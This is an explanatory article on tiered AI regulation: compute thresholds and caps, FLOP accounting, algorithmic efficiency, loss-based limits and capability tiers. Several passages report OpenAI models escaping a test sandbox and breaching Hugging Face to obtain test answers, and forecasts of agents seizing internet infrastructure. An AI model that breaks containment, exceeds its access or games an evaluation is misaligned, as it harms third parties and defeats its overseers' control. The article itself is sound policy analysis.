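# Tiered limits on AI capability, computing power and self-improvement, and whether they can be enforced

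## What would be limited, and who would be bound

Tiered limits on AI are rules that become stricter as an AI system becomes more capable, or as more computing power goes into building it. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and AI companies have proposed many such schemes. Most restrict at least one of three things: how much computing power a developer may use, the use of AI to build better AI, and the release of finished models. They differ more in whom they bind. Almost all bind the few companies building the most advanced AI. Some also bind chip makers, data centres and governments, and rules that ban an activity for everyone also bind private individuals.

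### How a model is made, adapted and run

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, which start out random. To train a language model, a computer runs a piece of text through the function, measures how far the predicted next word is from the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It then does the same with the next piece of text, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Whatever the model learns is stored in the weights.

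Developers then adapt the model through post-training, which is further training on examples of good answers, people's ratings, or problems with checkable solutions. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage. Inference means running the trained model to get answers or actions. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, and one answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, though answering millions of users takes a lot.

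A trained model's weights can be stored and copied as a file. Anyone with a copy can run the model without asking the developer, and can train it further, which may undo some of the effects of post-training. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight".

All of this arithmetic happens on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, put the price of the usual Nvidia chips at $10,000 to $40,000 each. The largest AI models do not fit on one chip, so developers link great numbers of chips in data centres with fast cables. "Compute" is the computing power used to train or run a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the compute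 of a training run is the total number of such operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "foundation models" for general-purpose models that take a great deal of data and compute to produce and can then serve many applications. "Frontier models" are the most capable of these.

### Compute, self-improvement and release

A limit on compute can apply to a single training run or to how a company divides its compute between uses. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests a possible rule of the second kind in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including making models more capable.

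Limits on self-improvement restrict what compute is used for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines recursive self-improvement by its end point, when an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. The term also covers the process leading to that point, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces more capable AI, which then does even more of the research. Self-modification is narrower and means that a system changes its own weights, code, goals or controls. A rule might forbid or slow either one. One option Lifland and colleagues list is a waiting period of perhaps nine months before a company may use a newly trained model for AI research.

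Limits on release govern who can use a finished model and in what form. The US government was already imposing such limits in the summer of 2026, without any published scheme of tiers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. A developer can withdraw a model that it serves from its own machines, but it can't recall weights once they are published.

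Release limits also come too late to cover a model during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. According to OpenAI, one of the models was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so release limits would not have applied to it.

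### Thresholds, caps and tiers

A law can use an amount of training compute as a threshold or a cap. A developer who exceeds a threshold must report the run, test the model or publish a safety plan, and may then carry on. A cap bars everyone from exceeding the amount, either outright or without approval.

If lawmakers set a threshold too low, some developers do needless paperwork, but a cap set too low stops useful research. A cap also gives people a much stronger reason to hide what they are doing, so it needs much better checking. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise policymakers to plan for changing the measure as well as the number.

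The other choice is what to sort models by. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so a tier set by compute can apply in advance, but compute is only a stand-in for danger. A tier set by tested ability, such as skill at finding software flaws, is more closely tied to the harm that worries people, but the tests can't be run until a model exists, and somebody has to judge the results. The Hugging Face breach shows how awkward that judgement can be. OpenAI's policy has a "critical" tier, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the episode may have reached that tier, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did.

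### The parties

Nearly every proposal would bind frontier developers first, because they are few and easy to find. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a federal agency that would license the training and deployment of models and concentrate on four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report to the agency.

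There are even fewer chip manufacturers. The Asterisk essay counted fewer than two dozen facilities in the world that could produce advanced AI chips. Manufacturers could record each chip's serial number and owner, or build restrictions into the chip. Data centre owners, often cloud companies that rent the centres out, could report very large training runs and check their customers' identities, much as banks do.

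States enforce the rules at home and could also bind one another by treaty, since a domestic limit is less effective if chips or developers can move to a country without one. Export controls are a blunt way to keep chips from leaving.

Private individuals are the test case for enforcement. Some of the American bills already include prison terms, but mainly for people who work for AI companies. Khanna's criminal penalties, for instance, would apply to employees who disable safeguards and to those who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Employers keep records of such people, and auditors can watch them. Somebody at home with a downloaded open-weight model has no licence to lose and no auditor. That person could not afford to train a frontier model, but the developer has already paid for the training. An ordinary computer or a few rented chips may be enough to run a smaller model, adapt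 it, or use it to work on improving AI. A threshold on training compute does not cover these activities. How much that matters depends on how capable the open models are. To close the gap, an authority would have to act earlier, by restricting the publication of weights or access to chips, or else monitor what people do with their own machines, which would soon conflict with constitutional rights.

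Even companies that want stricter rules are cautious about open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 letter supporting them (Willison, 2026), but said it had never advocated banning them. It also warned that they could be misused for cyberattacks and biological attacks.

### From counting chips to pacing AI research

Chips are harder to copy than data and algorithms. Researchers at OpenAI made this point in 2020, writing that chips consist of materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable". By 2023 the idea had grown into specific proposals. The Asterisk essay describes a register of advanced chips, updated at every sale, and a requirement to register large training runs in advance. In the same year, an open letter called for a pause on the largest training runs, and a draft treaty proposed a worldwide cap on their size.

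President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 both imposed duties above a threshold of training compute, but neither prohibited exceeding it. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

In 2026 the argument shifted from the size of models to the speed at which AI builds AI. On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The Hugging Face disclosure followed on 21 July. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies released an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and the number of signatories soon passed 1,300.

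Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the letter in full. The signers wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional means of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to a tally that Mowshowitz quotes, based on LinkedIn headcounts, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

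The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects comments from the signers, whose views differed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. The letter is good evidence that many insiders wanted the option of slowing AI development, but weak evidence that they supported any particular way of doing it.

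On 12 September, Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, which Amodei took as a sign that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents that behaved no better might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The damage figure is Amodei's own forecast, and the essay gives no calculation for it.

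The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

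Pacing in this sense would allow training to continue. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed a one-page White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of self-regulation. Amodei signed it and called it "a start". Meanwhile, members of Congress drafted bills ranging from bans on superintelligence or self-improving models to the SAFE AI Act, a draft that would let a federal agency limit the growth of AI capabilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rated that draft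 the strongest of three serious bills under discussion in early December.

### Motives and objections

Supporters of limits mostly fear that people will lose control of AI systems, or that other people will misuse them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* treats automated research as something that could amplify these risks. A newer motive is to gain time for safety work. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about how a dangerous model would behave from the weak models of that time. On this view, current models are worth studying, and an extra year or two spent on them could greatly reduce the risk. That argument depends on the time going to safety research, which a cap on compute alone would not guarantee.

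The plainest objection is that delay does harm, and Amodei states it as strongly as any opponent. He says AI might cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If that forecast is anywhere near right, slowing AI down would also lead to preventable deaths.

Foreign competition probably matters more in Washington. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), President Trump describes AI as a race with China that the United States is winning and intends to keep winning. Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. This argument holds only if Chinese progress depends heavily on American work.

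Some critics worry about who would hold the power. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that companies will capture the evaluators who watch them unless government enforcement backs those evaluators. Karpf objects to letting the industry write its own rules and would want more public enforcement instead. But public enforcement also concentrates power. Lifland and colleagues concede that their preferred scheme, in which officials regulate according to assessed risk, gives a malicious or incompetent government more room to do harm than cruder rules do.

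Checking compliance requires surveillance. An authority can use a register of chips to see who owns them, and advance registration of training runs to see what the owners intend to do. For a few large companies, this intrusion mainly affects trade secrets. Extending the same checks to everyone who owns a capable computer would amount to monitoring what private people do at home.

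## How computing power is counted and why fixed limits weaken

Anyone who wants to sort models by training compute first has to count it. The usual estimate is a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per weight for each token. Predicting the next token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these the estimate includes only the weights in use.

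Meta reported that the larger of the two Llama 3 models it released in April 2024 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With the same model, Meta would have passed 10^25 FLOP at about 24 trillion tokens and 10^26 at about 240 trillion. A few months later it released a model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Meta reported.

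An inspector can also estimate computing power from the hardware, by multiplying the hours the chips ran by their top speed and by the share of that speed they reached. Meta reported about 6.4 million chip-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model, on Nvidia H100 chips that can do about 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, that would be 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. But chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, and if they average 40% of top speed, the total drops to about 9 × 10^24. Whether the run exceeds 10^25 therefore depends on the speed assumed, and even the lower figure is nearly 50% higher than the formula's result. This uncertainty hardly matters for a duty to report, but it would matter a good deal for a cap with penalties.

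### What belongs in the total

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They leave out test runs and everything the developer does to the model after pretraining.

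Chips can work with 4-bit, 8-bit, 16-bit or longer numbers, but a plain count of operations treats them all alike. One proposed conversion into "standard FLOPs" would count a 4-bit multiplication as 0.7, an 8-bit one as 1, a 16-bit one as 1.2 and a 32-bit one as 1.3. Under that conversion, a run of 9 × 10^24 multiplications stays below 10^25 in 8-bit arithmetic but comes to 1.08 × 10^25 in 16-bit. These factors are only suggestions, and ideally regulators would base them on experiments that vary just the number format.

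Reused models and machine-written training text raise a harder problem, because much of the computing behind a model may have happened before its own training began. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, offers the most thorough answer in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025). For any output of a model, he defines a "compute causal graph" containing every computation whose result, if different, could have changed that output. The graph includes training, data preparation and running the model. If some of the training data came from another AI model, it also includes the computing behind that model, and so on back to a point where a human significantly changed the input. In doubtful cases, a computation counts. A model's training compute is the total of the computations in the graph that led to the model.

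For a model trained once on human writing, this count gives the same result as the usual estimate. The count for a fine-tuned model, which is a model trained further for a particular purpose, includes the original model's full total plus the computing power used for the fine-tuning and its data. The count for a distilled model, which learns from a larger model's outputs, also includes the computing power used to train the larger model.

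By the formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, far below any threshold now in law. If some of those tokens were answers from Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, the total under Aguirre's rules rises more than fiftyfold, to about 3.9 × 10^25. Including the larger model's training makes sense because the small model may have picked up abilities that only the larger one could have discovered. But the rules set no minimum share of training tokens that must come from another model before its computing power counts. Read literally, they would give the same total to a hobbyist's model that learned from a few thousand such answers, so a workable law would need a lower limit of some kind.

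Failed experiments also complicate the count. Aguirre does not count trial models that a developer discards "on the basis of human judgment". Trials that an AI system sorts through would presumably count, because the sorting is itself a computation that affects the result. A developer's official total could therefore rise as AI takes over more of the research, even if the experiments stay the same.

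Post-training used to take too little compute to matter. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes it as far less compute-intensive than pretraining. But much of the recent gain in ability has come from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of overall capability and o3 scored 149, and Lorica credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. An estimate based on pretraining alone would leave out whatever compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning.

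### The thresholds now in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Act counts compute broadly, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before release. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September survey of how governments regulate compute, lists the threshold as in force and unchanged.

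Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, that threshold would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This rule burdens small developers much less than Aguirre's accounting, which counts a model's total compute against everyone who modifies it.

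In the United States, President Biden's executive order, now revoked, required reporting above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP as legally separate from the original. Its successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. Developers above the threshold must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. *Notes*, a page of short research updates from the AI evaluator METR, groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as measures covering frontier developers.

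These thresholds now cover more than the handful of models they once did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the biggest runs have probably passed 10^26. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard the research group updated in November, gives the same growth rate. At that pace, the largest runs grow from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 17 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year, but this is mainly a nuisance for the companies and less worrying than what happens below the threshold.

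### How a fixed number drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C FLOP permits models that would once have needed

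C × g^t

If g = 3, a cautious figure, then after three years a developer under a cap of 10^25 can build what would have needed 27 times as much computing power at the start, or 2.7 × 10^26. The European threshold dates from mid-2024. At the same rate, by the end of 2026 a developer could stay just under it and match a 2024 model trained with about 1.6 × 10^26, which would have been over the American threshold as well.

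How fast g really is remains surprisingly unsettled. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of published estimates from 3 to 60. Others go lower:

| Estimate | Yearly factor g | What 10^25 FLOP would match after three years |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| *The Closing Window*, bottom of range | 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
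| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10 | 1 × 10^28 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, weighted mean | 60 | 2.2 × 10^30 |

The figure in the last row is an arithmetic result, not a forecast. It is thousands of times larger than any run so far, and nobody knows what a model of that size could have done.

The high estimates come from looking at released models. For each level of ability, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line through the models that reached it with record-low compute. Averaging the slopes with subjective weights gives 60× a year, while their median is 16×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets 2× to 400× with a similar approach, with a median of about 10×, but its authors consider the method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also puts the improvement in pretraining at several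 times a year, and its author distrusts the specific numbers too.

The high estimates are probably high partly because they measure models catching up with existing ones. A small model that learned from a large one looks very efficient if only its own training counts. Much of that efficiency would disappear under Aguirre's accounting, because the computing power used to train the large model would count toward the small model's total. How fast a cap weakens therefore depends partly on what the law counts.

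The low estimates raise a different complication, which is that many measured gains depend on the size of the training run, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The paper extrapolates a total improvement of 3,360-fold, and changes that help more at larger scale account for a factor of 1,309. That leaves only about 2.6-fold (3,360 divided by 1,309) for everything else, over a period that must be about eleven years at the paper's own rate. If this is right, g varies with scale, and large developers get most of the benefit while somebody training far below the frontier gets much less.

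A small-scale experiment is consistent with this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took an openly published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made huge runs possible, which a measure of compute saved does not capture.

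A fixed threshold weakens under all of these estimates. Even at a factor of 2.1 a year, a regulator would have to cut the threshold by more than half every year to hold the permitted ability steady. At 3, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 10^25 in about two years, and at 10 it would have to do so in one. Depending on the estimate, a cap could stay useful for anywhere from several years to a few months after it becomes law.

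*The Closing Window* argues that lowering the compute limit helps only while the authorities can see the machines used for training. As the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks, training could move to clusters too small for anyone to monitor. In the paper's extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough to train such a model, and compute limits would probably become unworkable.

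### Falling prices

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of getting a given test score from an AI model has fallen about 13-fold a year. This figure often comes up in this argument, but it does not belong in the formula. Their clearest example is a doctoral-level science exam. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The cost fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

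This is the price of running a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper and when competition leads companies to cut their margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes. It found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After restricting the data to open models, to limit the effect of competition, and removing the fall in hardware prices, it estimated that algorithms improved about 3-fold a year.

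A model can take less computing power to run because its developer used more to train it. Under the formula, a developer who halves the number of parameters and doubles the amount of text uses the same computing power for training, and each answer takes about half as much to produce. Adding still more text increases the computing power used for training, but can make up for some of the ability that the smaller model loses. Patel and Han say frontier models may now train on up to 100 times as much data as would be best for training alone, largely to save on running costs later. Putting 13 into C × g^t would treat all of this as progress in training efficiency.

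### Measuring prediction error instead

If compute is a poor stand-in for ability, regulators could measure something closer to ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training, so a lower number is better. Unlike a count of FLOP, it reflects better methods as well as bigger runs. Under this proposal, companies would agree on common limits and commit not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

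To support the idea, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same private sample of its code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

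Loss falls when a developer uses more compute and also when it uses compute better. The graph doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't show that g has risen sevenfold. The difference matters for a compute cap, which would have blocked improvement from larger runs but done little about improvement from better methods.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then in early 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had plenty of unused computing power to draw on. The post's author doesn't claim to know this is true but calls it the hypothesis to beat. It would mean that part of the steep line is a backlog clearing, and that the trend may flatten again.

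The data are also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. OpenAI admits that the sample of held-out text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Mowshowitz also points out a more serious problem, which is that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being nearly three years apart. Anyone enforcing a limit on loss during those years would have seen almost no change, even as OpenAI's models learned to reason through hard problems.

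Two weeks after Pachocki's post, Anthropic's chief science officer made a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not register reinforcement learning at all. According to Lorica's account of Kaplan's post, a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. A count of compute over all of training does include reinforcement learning. Neither measure looks sufficient alone, and using both would still miss what happens after training ends.

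### Compute used after training

A trained model often does better when it uses more computing power to work on a problem (inference), for example by writing out more reasoning or choosing the best of several attempts. Ansari compared the EU's threshold, the revoked American one and Britain's emerging code of practice and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference computing. SB 53, which isn't in that comparison, also defines frontier models by their training. Later work and heavier use can therefore give a model trained below a threshold abilities that legislators expected only above it.

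Adding inference to the total would not solve this. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, so a thousand-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model takes about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. The model would have to produce 45 billion such answers to match the compute used to train it. A popular service might reach that number in weeks, but the total would only show that many people had asked it questions. A regulator would be far more interested in a model that wrote ten million tokens on a single very hard problem, which would use less than a millionth of the training compute.

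Aguirre proposes measuring a rate instead, and capping it as well as training compute. The "inference compute rate" is the computing that goes into each new output divided by the time since the last one. For one model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. An authority could estimate it from the hardware without reading anyone's questions. But a large cluster serving millions of people also has a high rate, so the measure still doesn't distinguish heavy ordinary use from one exceptionally powerful use. Telling them apart would require looking at individual requests, which Ansari notes affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not.

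### Filters and caps

The AI researcher Sara Hooker has made the best-known case against compute thresholds. As Ansari summarises it, Hooker calls them shortsighted because more compute does not reliably mean more risk. The thresholds leave out improvements at inference, and they depend on a stable relationship between training compute and ability that the evidence does not support.

Some of the evidence for that comes from people who favour thresholds. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that loss falls smoothly as compute rises, but practical abilities can arrive in jumps. Early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps mostly reflect all-or-nothing scoring, in which a nearly correct sum gets no credit. The article argues in response that all-or-nothing results are often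 the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Either way, nobody can say in advance how many FLOP it takes for a particular danger to begin.

Defenders of thresholds accept most of this and propose a smaller role for them. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute should serve as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models then help decide what precautions to require. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes the same position. Compute has three practical advantages that no test of ability combines: developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

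This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since testing can soon clear them. It is a weaker answer to Hooker's point about inference, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the testing stage. It doesn't help a cap at all, because a cap has no testing stage unless somebody can grant exceptions. Regulators would have to rely on the compute limit alone to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, which Heim and Koessler would leave to testing.

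Both kinds of rule need someone who can change the number. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new Act, and starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the state's definitions still make sense. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers could prove their systems safe. But each time the limit is lowered, the rule covers smaller developers. If a regulator divided a threshold of 10^26 by three every year, it would reach 10^24 in just over four years. A rule written for a few of the richest companies would then apply to anyone who could train a model a sixth the size of Meta's 2024 model.

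## Tiers based on tested abilities, and the limits on release attached to them

A limit on a model's abilities can stay fixed, whereas a limit on training compute has to fall every year to keep permitting the same level of ability. If the concern is that a model could break into a power company's network, it doesn't matter whether the developer needed 10^26 FLOP to build it or 10^24. AI companies have sorted models by ability in their own safety policies since 2023, and legislators have begun to adopt this approach.

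Whoever writes a rule that ties release limits to tested abilities has four decisions to make. They name a danger, such as cyberattacks on essential services, and choose a test for it, perhaps a set of simulated networks that the model tries to break into. They then set a pass mark and decide what happens to a model that reaches it, which could be extra safeguards, a narrower release or a ban. If the pass mark is ten out of 20 networks, a model that breaks into 11 goes into a stricter tier than one that breaks into nine, although a gap that small could easily be luck.

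### Aguirre's count of strong properties

*Keep the Future Human* bases its tiers on autonomy, generality and intelligence rather than on a list of dangers. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including ones its developer never trained it for, and learns new ones well. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

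A system's tier depends mostly on how many of the properties it is strong in. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence, and GPT-4 only in generality, so both belong in RT-1. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games without being given the rules, is strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it in RT-2. Several tiers require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

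| Tier | What puts a system there | Required for training | Required for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; may include a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | A safety case that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, plus independent safety audits, with approval in every country of use |
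| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan by the developer's national authority | A safety case guaranteeing that limit on risk, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |
| RT-4 | Over 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in use | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

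Aguirre published these tiers in 2025, and the leading models have since clustered near the top. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face planned and carried out a long operation that nobody had asked for, so their autonomy is hard to call weak. If every frontier model is now in RT-3, only the compute limit in RT-4 distinguishes them.

Counting strong properties also puts very different narrow systems in the same tier. An expert-level tool for designing pathogens might, like AlphaFold, have just one strong property, so its developer could train it without telling anyone. An authority could still demand a safety case before deployment, but by then the tool would exist. A developer seeking RT-3 approval must apply before training, when nobody can yet test whether the system will be strong in all three properties. The developer would have to forecast the result, probably from the planned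 compute and the abilities of earlier models.

Aguirre would back the tiers with civil liability. Anyone who trains or operates an advanced system with all three properties would have to pay for harm it causes, even if they had taken reasonable care, and a victim could recover the whole sum from any one responsible party. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A developer could return to ordinary liability, which in the United States depends on fault, by showing that the system is weak, narrow, safe, or unable to do much without direct human involvement. A developer could also qualify by staying under a compute limit at least ten times lower than the caps. This would require only credible estimates of compute, so small companies would not have to argue about what their models can do.

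### The companies' own tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each kind of danger it tracks. The company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical capability as one that "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". The text dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that it was still the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks.

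In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, OpenAI's safeguards must also "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development, irrespective of deployment plans". That wording would cover a research prototype like the one involved in the Hugging Face breach.

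OpenAI has already had to apply the upper level to an uncertain case. In a 2026 announcement, it wrote that, based on test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Failing to rule out an ability is a much weaker finding than demonstrating it. Acting on the weaker finding is cautious, but the case also shows that a clear definition helps little when the test results are unclear.

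Anthropic had reached the same position a year earlier. Its original policy matched levels of ability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. One trigger was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with only basic technical training. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the corresponding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model had that ability.

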